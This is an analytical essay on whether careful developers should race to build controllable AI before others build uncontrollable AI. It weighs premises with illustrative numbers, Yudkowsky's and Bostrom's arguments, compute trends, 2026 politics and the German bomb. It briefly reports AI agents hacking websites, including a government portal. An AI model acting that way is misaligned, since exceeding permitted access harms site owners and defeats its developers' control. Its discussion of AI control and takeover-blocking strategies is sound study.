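# If uncontrollable AI is coming anyway, should careful developers build controllable AI first?

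## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Some AI developers and some writers on AI risk argue that someone is going to build a powerful AI system that nobody can control. They conclude that careful developers should build a controllable one first, so that the world has some protection when the dangerous system arrives.

This is the inevitability argument. It dates back to at least 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, published a full version. Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later used their own versions to explain why people who fear AI should build it. In autumn 2026, the argument underlay a public dispute over whether careful companies should stop work without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

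### The terms

Powerful AI means, roughly, systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Writers often call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), and use "superintelligence" for one far more capable than any human.

A controllable system is one that its developers can reliably direct, correct and shut down, even when it is highly capable. An uncontrollable system is capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and its developers cannot reliably direct, correct or shut it down. A weak chatbot that ignores its instructions fits neither definition, because its developers cannot reliably direct it but it could not do catastrophic harm.

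Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Control, a related but distinct idea, is people's ability to intervene if the system's goals turn out to be wrong.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. A developer's lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, measured in time. A careful developer takes catastrophic risk seriously and makes real sacrifices to reduce it. People disagree about whether any existing company fits that description.

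### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five claims.

1. Someone will build an uncontrollable system.
2. A careful developer that builds first would build a safer one.
3. That safer system would reduce the harm from later, uncontrollable ones.
4. Joining the race does not worsen the danger by more than it helps.
5. Acting on this reasoning is morally permissible.

Proponents often take premise 1 for granted. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* complains that certain circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and discuss only when it will come and whether anyone can align it. Others do argue that AGI is coming. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* counts the economist Tyler Cowen among the many who have essentially said that nobody can prevent AGI for very long. Even if Cowen is right, this doesn't establish premise 1, which is about an *uncontrollable* system. Somebody could be sure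 that AGI is coming and still think that every developer capable of building it will also manage to control it, in which case careful developers would have no uncontrollable AI to get ahead of.

The third premise, that one safe system would do something about the next unsafe one, tends to be assumed without argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published by the research group Forethought, describes a common view on which the outcome depends entirely on alignment: either people fail at it and permanently lose power, or they succeed and use the aligned system to solve all their other problems. On that view, premise 3 follows from premise 2. The paper rejects the view, and anyone who agrees has to argue for premise 3 separately.

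Suppose a careful company has one careless rival, with invented numbers for the risks. If the company stays out, there is a 50% chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe. If the company builds first, there is a 10% chance that its own system causes one. If its system works, it averts 60% of the catastrophes the rival would otherwise cause. The total risk of building is then 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40), or 28%, so building is safer than staying out. Removing the premises one at a time shows how much this conclusion depends on each.

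| Premise removed | What changes | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | The rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | The company's own system is as dangerous as the rival's, at 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | The company's system averts nothing | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | Competition makes both careless: the company's risk rises to 30%, the rival's to 90% | 50% | 55% |

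Each time, staying out becomes the safer choice. Removing premise 5, by contrast, leaves the comparison at 28% against 50%. But the company itself would then be imposing a 10% chance of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and someone who thinks nobody may do that will reject the conclusion regardless of the figures.

The argument can also fail if the company would be somewhat safer than the others, but not by enough. With the other numbers unchanged, building is no longer the better choice once the company's own chance of disaster passes 37.5%.

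### Four conclusions

People who accept some or all of the premises recommend quite different things, and much confusion comes from defending a strong recommendation with reasons that support only a weak one.

The mildest option is to do safety research. The case for it requires only a real possibility that someone will build an uncontrollable system, which is a much weaker claim than premise 1, and some prospect that builders will use the results. It doesn't depend on premise 2 or premise 3, because researchers don't have to build a powerful system. Premise 4 matters only to the extent that safety findings also make AI more capable, and few people doubt that the research is permissible.

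Working at the frontier requires a stronger justification. People who help build advanced systems, either to study them or to influence others who build them, need premises 4 and 5 to hold in full. They also need some assurance that the systems they help build are not themselves the danger. They can replace premise 3 with the claim that knowledge or influence gained at the frontier does some good.

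The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made this case in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Haggstrom, 2014). He thought slower progress towards AI would usually be safer, yet he had joined two projects that ultimately aimed at AGI. He argued that the speed of AI progress matters less than the ratio between that speed and how fast people learn to control AI. The share of AI researchers who cared about control was "currently dismally low", he said, and he could raise it a little by working among them and more by persuading others. His defence doesn't depend on anybody finishing first. He added that he might be deluding himself.

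The argument for being first works only if all five premises hold in close to their strongest form. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if a better outcome isn't available, "second-best would be for the good guys to win a race". Using this fallback argument also requires showing that the better outcome is out of reach. Katja Grace challenges that step in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. If the fear is that someone will build a ruinous machine, she observes, one response is to build another machine sooner, and another is to make sure nobody builds such machines. She found very little interest in the second response among the AI safety people she knew.

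The strongest recommendation is to accelerate and to block rivals. It requires all five premises, three of them in a stronger form. The safer system must be able to prevent other systems from being built, rather than only soften their effects. The race must be worth speeding up, which is a stronger claim than that it is worth joining. And the permission in premise 5 must cover acts against other people, possibly against other states.

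In *Winning arms races*, the writer Gwern argues that winning a race to AGI doesn't by itself block rivals from building it. Suppose America gets AGI and China is a year behind. America could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, lobby the United Nations for a ban enforced by air strikes, sell or share the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of 10% growth before the rival systems arrive. Gwern asks what the point of winning was if nobody has chosen among these options. A lead only provides time, and premise 3 requires someone to use that time to create protection.

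### Yudkowsky's case for going first

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain a superhuman AI by force, so safety had to come from the AI's goals. He wrote that its makers were "not striving to create a predictable tool". If they could no longer overrule it, a Friendly AI would count, on the definitions above, as an uncontrollable system with good intentions. People who make the argument today mostly promise something more modest, a system that accepts correction.

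He wanted to hurry because computing was getting cheaper. The more computing power is available, he argued, the less brilliance it takes to build an AI. But making the AI Friendly depends on design and understanding, which faster chips don't make easier. So over time, more people become able to build an AI without more becoming able to build a Friendly one. Eventually a lone programmer could build an AI, or one could arise by accident. He concluded that the best time to build Friendly AI is soon after AI first becomes feasible, while only the most capable researchers can build it.

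He then considered the obvious alternative, which was to give up AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists. Even if the United States and most other nations adopted a ban, computing would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of individuals. Before anyone claimed to be able to halt computing worldwide, he wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case. He also thought a failed ban would do harm, because it would drive AI projects out of public view and leave the field to groups less likely to care about Friendliness.

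This reasoning drew on a point about how people choose between risks. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding extinction risk altogether and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk, while another carries a certain 20% risk. Someone who finds every such risk equally unacceptable may prefer the first policy, even though its overall risk is about 86%. Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to relinquish AI were making this mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers, which he offered to illustrate a bias rather than as estimates for AI.

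For premise 2, he predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careful project would therefore not be much slower than a careless one, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. For premise 3, he described a "Sysop Scenario", in which one Friendly superintelligence becomes something like an operating system for the solar system and steps in whenever anyone tries to create a hostile one. He argued that if the field were left open to many independent superintelligences, a hostile one would eventually appear, just as turning over cards from a deck eventually reveals the ace of spades.

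The resulting advice was "selective support", meaning that anyone who wants to influence the order in which technologies arrive should speed up the one they prefer. Unlike a ban, this does some good even with one supporter. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, still preferred this approach and called such plans "local" strategies, as opposed to "majoritarian" ones, which need most people to cooperate. He noted that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

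People who were close to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still disagree about whether it intended to build friendly AI itself. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, treats this as MIRI's plan around 2013. In the comments on the post, one reader who had spent about a decade around MIRI remembered a programme of technical research, building up a field and improving the judgment of decision-makers. Another pointed to a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky summed up the founding thought: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The video shows that the reasoning was there early on, but not how much of the institute's later work followed from it.

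Wei Dai objected in 2004, urging the institute to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. Looking back, he gives five reasons, bearing on nearly every premise, why the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. The institute was relying on new and contested philosophy. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so the plan was pointless if the team refused to switch the system on and reckless if it went ahead. Success would have put world-altering power in the hands of a small group. Most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted that group. And the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, while drowning out calls for a pause.

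Steven Byrnes replied to Wei Dai, saying he was about a quarter playing devil's advocate. He doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to the goal. If MIRI did speed things up, he thought, it did so by talking publicly about superintelligence, which is a separate decision from trying to build it and was roughly what Wei Dai had recommended. His main reply was that listing the plan's faults proves little, because its supporters already thought it was a very bad plan and that every other plan was worse. The plan has to be compared with its alternatives, and if the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence, the comparison depends on whether that is feasible.

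That seems right as a point of logic, and it shows that the argument depends on premise 1. Without that premise, the plan has faults and no advantages. According to one participant in the same discussion, Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has since changed sides on the practical question and now works for an international ban on the technology, much like the measures he dismissed in 2001.

### Bostrom on order and on second-guessing

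The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these questions to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Two of its ideas are directly relevant to the inevitability argument.

The argument draws partly on the principle of differential technological development. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, says that policy should slow dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise the risk to humanity's existence, and accelerate beneficial ones. Bostrom paired this principle with a conjecture that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can give. If nobody can stop a technology forever, people can still try to influence when it arrives and which technologies come before it.

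The principle doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Someone who follows it might slow AI down while others work on control, and the seminar lists slower development of superintelligence among the policies to consider. The inevitability argument applies the principle to the order in which two kinds of AI are built, with controllable AI first and uncontrollable AI later or never.

Yudkowsky's forecast of how much effort safety will take supports premise 2, because it suggests that being careful adds little work. But it also makes it harder to speed up only the safe kind of AI. If a careful project spends less than a tenth as much effort on safety as on everything else, at least nine-tenths of its work is work that a careless project also needs. Speeding up the careful project would therefore help careless ones too, unless the careful developer can keep its other discoveries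 to itself.

The other idea is "second-guessing", Bostrom's term for choosing what to do or say by predicting how other people will react. He borrowed his example from Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, and Haggstrom reproduces it. The example concerns some dangerous technology X.

1. X carries great risks.
2. Reducing them will take a period of serious preparation.
3. That preparation will begin only when broad sectors of society take the prospect of X seriously.
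4. They will take it seriously only once a large research effort to develop X is under way.
5. The earlier that effort starts, the longer it will take to succeed, because it has less existing technology to build on.
6. So an earlier start means a longer period of preparation and a greater reduction in risk.
7. So a serious effort to develop X should start immediately.

This reasoning turns a reason for stopping into a reason for starting at once. Its fourth step resembles the inevitability argument because the planner treats other people's behaviour as fixed. Here, that behaviour is their refusal to prepare until something dangerous is being built, and the planner designs the whole strategy around it. Premise 1 treats other people's decision to build in the same way. In both cases, the planner could have put the effort into changing the behaviour instead.

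The fifth and sixth steps can also be disputed. A large effort attracts money and talent, which bring X sooner, and the public may be slow to notice. Starting early gives more time to prepare only if neither effect is large.

Bostrom presented this as the kind of reasoning people are drawn to in politics, and he had moral doubts about it. People who try to outwit one another in this way waste effort and make it harder for anyone to learn what others really think. Haggstrom shares these doubts. He could have used the seven steps to excuse his own AGI work but preferred not to, and he warns that if everyone says only what is strategically useful, nobody will know what anyone believes anymore.

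### The same reasoning in a rival's hands

The main counterargument is that all five premises refer to "a careful developer" rather than a particular one, so every competitor can apply them to itself.

Two developers might each believe that its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other's 50%. Each would then conclude that it must build its system first. At most one of them is right about who is safer, and possibly neither is. But each now has a well-funded rival hurrying to build AI, which strengthens the case for premise 1. Whenever one speeds up, the other has more reason to do the same, and the argument never gives either a reason to stop. Reasoning that starts from the danger of AI can therefore justify any amount of acceleration towards it, and acting on it may produce the system whose arrival it assumed.

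Politicians already use the race argument without the part about careful developers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who said when ordering AI into a range of military systems that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This reasoning keeps premise 1, with China as the "someone", but drops premise 2. *Against Racing to AGI* calls the general position "AGI Racing" and defines it, without mentioning care, as the view that it is in the interest of major actors, especially powerful nations, to build highly capable AI before their competitors can.

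A defender can answthat an argument doesn't become false when the wrong people use it. If one developer is much safer than the rest, the premises may hold only for that developer, even though others make the same argument. Premise 4 is also supposed to limit acceleration, since it rules out any that reduces safety more than it improves it.

The answer is logically sound, but the developer applying it has a stake in the result. It judges for itself whether it is the safe one and whether its entry does more good than harm, and it gains money, prestige and power if it decides yes. Its sincere belief in its own care doesn't set it apart, because its rivals can just as easily believe the same of themselves. The exception therefore needs a test that outsiders can check and that a careless developer would fail. Yudkowsky described the general problem in 2001, when he was arguing against regulation.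 He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as someone else says the same thing.

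## Will someone build uncontrollable AI anyway?

The first premise combines three claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI at some time.
2. Someone will build it by a certain date, such as within ten years.
3. What they build will be uncontrollable.

The first claim is the easiest to defend, but on its own it gives nobody a reason to hurry, because the danger could be two centuries away. A company needs all three claims to justify trying to be first, and evidence for one may not support the others.

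Evidence for the second claim comes largely from extending trends. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then converted scores on that scale into the time a person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. If the trend they found continues, AI systems in October 2028 would complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated AI capabilities over the following year. Ho and colleagues warn that the trend could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems take over AI research.

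This gives some reason to expect powerful AI within years rather than centuries. It doesn't show whether developers will be able to control that AI, since a system that can do four months of human work might still obey them.

The third claim depends on whether people learn to control powerful AI before they build it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. If that is still true when the first such system is built, that system will be uncontrollable. Recent incidents suggest that the problem remains. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other AI companies then reported similar incidents. These companies failed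 to control their agents despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

The number of developers matters too, because only one of them has to build an uncontrollable system. If five developers each have a 20% chance of building one, and their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. So the third claim can be likely even if most developers are competent. But it becomes less likely if powerful AI comes later or if fewer people build it, and both depend on what people do.

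### What Bostrom's conjecture covers

The most general argument for the first claim is the conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called this the technological completion conjecture, with the condition that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He also offered a more cautious version, in which people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run.

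He reasoned that research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If people neglect one line of research, they may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected line so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Yudkowsky made the same point about AI, arguing that cheaper computing would bring it within reach of ever smaller groups.

Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent and effective ban on uncontrollable AI would be an example of the second.

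The conjecture is conditional on development continuing, so it can't show by itself that anyone will build anything. People decide whether development continues, and governments can influence that decision through funding, law and treaties. Anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a ban is hopeless has assumed that development will continue, which is what the ban is meant to change.

The conjecture's condition is about science and technology as a whole, which leaves less room for policy than one might hope. Hardly anyone wants to end all research. If only AI research stopped, progress in chips, mathematics and neuroscience would probably keep making AI easier to build, and a ban would become more tempting to break. But the conjecture gives no dates, and Bostrom thought the results would depend partly on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures in place when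 they do. He added that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

The conjecture also doesn't support the third claim. Uncontrollability is the lack of a capability, and nobody is trying to obtain it. If people can reliably control powerful AI at all, then control is also an important basic capability, and the conjecture predicts that they will eventually obtain it. Someone who fully accepts the conjecture should expect both powerful AI and the means to control it, but they can't infer from it which will come first.

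### Money, rivals and governments

The case that somebody will build powerful AI soon, with or without good control, rests mostly on incentives. Bengio cites estimates that put the value at stake in the quadrillions of dollars. Companies are spending accordingly. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI found, in a November 2026 analysis listed in its *Publications*, that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold.

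Military competition adds to the pressure. Bengio writes that many people in the West want to move faster because future AI might provide weapons for a decisive first strike, including in cyberspace. The Chinese government has the same fear about the United States.

The leading developers are also close together. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap represents roughly four months of progress. A single number can't capture everything a model does, and the comparison dates from late 2025. Still, if one of these companies had disappeared then, the others would soon have built what it was about to build.

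Governments could restrain AI developers, but the American government has refused. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes President Trump's reply that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He conceded that some regulation might be necessary but said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive.

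Trump repeated his position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. But he also said AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully.

At a conference in Shanghai in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for international cooperation on AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. At a later summit of the BRICS countries, he proposed a shared community for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Xi is friendlier to international rules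 than Trump is, but these proposals would spread AI to more countries and would not slow it down.

These statements are good evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about the next ten. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his stated reason for refusing, that China would win, would no longer apply if China stopped too. Garekar thinks significant safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a major incident, but that forecast doesn't cover what governments would do after one.

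### How fast the computing requirement falls

Even a willing government would have trouble keeping powerful AI out of reach. The obvious thing to limit is compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). But better algorithms and training data keep lowering the amount of compute that a given capability requires.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. In an influential 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving every 8.4 months is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

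Several other estimates are close to this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3, based on the cost of running a model rather than training one. Amodei's guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about 4.

Work on more recent models tends to give higher figures. Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of 6, but their range is 1 (no progress) to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

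Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The MIRI analysis also includes the training that follows. It measures catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the least compute anyone has needed to match an existing capability.

The differences become very large over five years. SB 53, a Californian law, classes a model as frontier when its training run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to monitor computing clusters about the size of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) or larger. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ would take it 200 years. The table shows how long the same cluster would take, five years from now, to produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today.

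| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Total fall over five years | Time on 16 H100s, five years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's and MIRI's 80% ranges | 32-fold | 6 years |
| 3-fold | Close to the 2024 study | 243-fold | 10 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000-fold | 18 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for one year | 3.2 million-fold | 33 minutes |
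| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 778 million-fold | 8 seconds |

The last row is not credible, because a rate measured over two years of frantic investment will probably not hold for five, especially if governments are limiting AI. But even the threefold rate would bring what is now a frontier model within reach of a cluster that inspectors could easily miss.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two problems for a limit on training runs as dangerous models come to need less compute. Regulators have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually people can train these models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

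MIRI tries to get around this by setting a low limit. Its proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of the Californian figure and somewhat less than some near-frontier models have already used. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require. Suppose it would take 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit would then stay below the requirement for about four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, two years if it fell tenfold and a year and a half if it fell twentyfold.

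A limit might achieve more than that, because some of the measured progress depends on the large training runs it would forbid. For example, developers can save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation copies capabilities that the parent already has, so developers couldn't use it to advance further if nobody were allowed to train a more capable parent.

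Better algorithms may also help small training runs less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older language model design to the transformer, which current models use. The advantage of that switch grows with the size of the training run. In small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. If this pattern continues, people confined to small clusters would make slower progress than the headline rates suggest. However, the experiments behind this finding were small, and Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a likelier explanation for that improvement, and a limit on compute would do little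 to stop people improving their data.

Governments could also restrict AI research. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit both compute and research into better algorithms. Such research leaves far less physical trace than a data centre, so the research limits would probably be the hardest part to enforce.

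### How few can build at the frontier

The falling requirement makes it cheaper to reproduce what the leaders have already done, but staying among the leaders is getting more expensive. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and would be roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if the trend continued. Very few organisations can spend $10 billion a quarter on computing, as Anthropic does. Paying for one big training run would not be enough for a newcomer either, because final training runs account for only a minority of what companies spend on compute for research and development, according to a newsletter headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

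The facilities take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes data centres that draw more than a gigawatt of power, compared with around 300 megawatts for Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer Epoch AI knew of when it published the article. The developer Crusoe aimed to finish one of these data centres in Texas about two years after construction began, while Meta expects its Hyperion cluster to take four or five years. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about another two years. Data centres this large are also hard to hide, and MIRI notes that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000.

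Chips are another bottleneck. Bengio observes that very few companies take part in making the most advanced ones, so governments may be able to control who gets them. The United States is already trying to do this. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, a few days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to require American licences for access to advanced chips through data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep China and other adversaries from using American chips located abroad. The administration opposes anything that would "stifle" AI, but it is trying to slow AI down in China, and it evidently thinks chip controls work well enough to be worth the trouble.

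These trends suggest that the number of people who could cause the disaster is small now and will grow. If the first uncontrollable system requires a frontier training run, only a handful of companies or governments could build it, and in principle they could all agree not to. If nobody acts for ten years, far more people may be able to build something equally dangerous, which would make it much more likely that someone will.

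### What voters and rivals might do

Most Americans favour slowing AI development. In a national poll cited by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on his site, thezvi, in autumn 2026, nearly 8 in 10 wanted to slow or stop it. Mowshowitz got the poll result from a one-line post by the betting site Polymarket, so it deserves less weight than the more detailed figures he quotes from the pollster David Shor. In Shor's data, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters had reminded them of the risk from China.

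But voters can want something without basing their vote on it. AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Politicians can ignore an opinion like that for a long time, although Shor also found that AI had gained as much importance in one week as in the previous year.

Mowshowitz relays an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, where senators of both parties apparently agreed that new laws were needed but disagreed about China. One argued that a tightly controlled society would never let such systems escape its control and would stop on its own, "so we're not really in a race". Another thought that China had no concern for human life. Neither view is evidence of what Beijing would do, but the disagreement shows that American policy on this point is less settled than Trump's speeches suggest.

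The inevitability argument also relies on an unstated assumption that a careful company's choice doesn't affect what the others do. Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 20% chance of building an uncontrollable system. If one leaves and nothing else changes, the chance that somebody builds one falls from 67% to 59%. This modest gain explains why people inside these companies feel that leaving would be futile.

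The departure might also affect the remaining four developers, by relieving the competitive pressure on them or by alarming the public enough to bring in regulation. If each one's chance falls to 15% as a result, the total falls to 48%. If they instead hire the departing company's staff, take over its customers and become more reckless, so that each has a 25% chance, the total rises slightly to 68%. As these invented numbers illustrate, the indirect effect of leaving can be larger than the direct one, and can either raise or lower the total.

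No leading AI company has shut down its frontier work and explained why, so the nearest evidence concerns individuals. Mowshowitz treats the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, as a tipping point in public attention to AI risk. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, said that a meeting he had arranged with one member of Congress ended up drawing about six. If a single employee can have an effect like this, a company that took this step could plausibly have a larger one. But passing legislation takes much more than attention, and the White House has so far not been persuaded.

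### Why "likely" is not "inevitable"

Delay can be valuable even if nobody can prevent powerful AI forever. For example, researchers might have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control it. If powerful AI arrives in three years, there would be a 73% chance that it arrives before they find one. If it arrives in ten years, the chance would be 35%. The seven-year delay would roughly halve the chance that powerful AI is uncontrollable when it arrives.

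Real research is less regular, and some of it may need more capable systems to study, so a halt could slow it too. A delay would also achieve little if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. A second reason to want time, according to Bengio, is that legislation, regulators and treaties take years or decades to put in place. He accepts that slowing down has a downside, such as finding a cure for cancer a bit later. Many of those harmed by that delay would be people who fall ill in the meantime.

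Bengio also answers people who say it is too late to prevent AGI. He grants that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles behind it, but he doesn't think this means market and geopolitical competition must decide everything else. He writes that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win". Governments have renounced biological weapons without making them impossible to build, and few people think that an imperfect ban on them is pointless.

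A defender of the inevitability argument can accept all this and drop the word "inevitable", because the first premise doesn't have to be close to certain for the argument to hold. The earlier example of a careful company and its careless rival assumed a 50% chance that the rival would cause a catastrophe, but building is safer than doing nothing as long as that chance is above about 16%.

Instead of building or doing nothing, the company could spend its money, expertise and reputation on lowering the rival's chance of building uncontrollable AI, for instance by campaigning for limits on chips and training runs. Building left a total risk of 28%, so not building would be better if these efforts cut the rival's chance from 50% to below 28%.

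The argument supports building only if the rival's chance of building uncontrollable AI stays above 28% whatever the company does instead. Current trends can't establish that, because the leading companies are all building now. The evidence does suggest that an uncontrollable system is likely if companies and governments carry on as they are. The US government's refusal to slow down makes it hard to change course in the next year or two, and falling compute requirements will make it harder later. Changing course is still possible because there are only a small number of companies, chip makers and very large data centres.

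## What do earlier feared races and abandoned technologies show?

Long before AI, people feared that a rival would build a dangerous technology first. In several of these cases, records that became public later show whether the rival was really trying to. In others, most of the people who could have pursued the technology did not.

### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, because he feared what people would do with it. But after German chemists split the uranium atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, urging him to support American work on uranium before Germany could build a bomb.

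The fear was reasonable at the time. Mark Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), a history of the physics institute at the centre of the German work, describes how the army took over the institute soon after the war began. In July 1940, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor would produce a new nuclear explosive, now called plutonium, and he later filed a patent application that described its use in a bomb. In April 1941, an émigré physicist in America passed on a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg, and that the United States should hurry.

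The two countries made opposite decisions in 1942. In June, Heisenberg expressed doubts about a bomb to a military delegation under Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, and Germany then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Research continued on a modest scale, mostly towards a reactor, but the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* quotes a secret British recording, made after the war, in which Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men in the spring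 of 1942.

That same June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American chain reaction work in Chicago, warned that German bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about what Germany was doing, but assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and were therefore acting on it. They did know much of it, but had judged the project too big and too slow.

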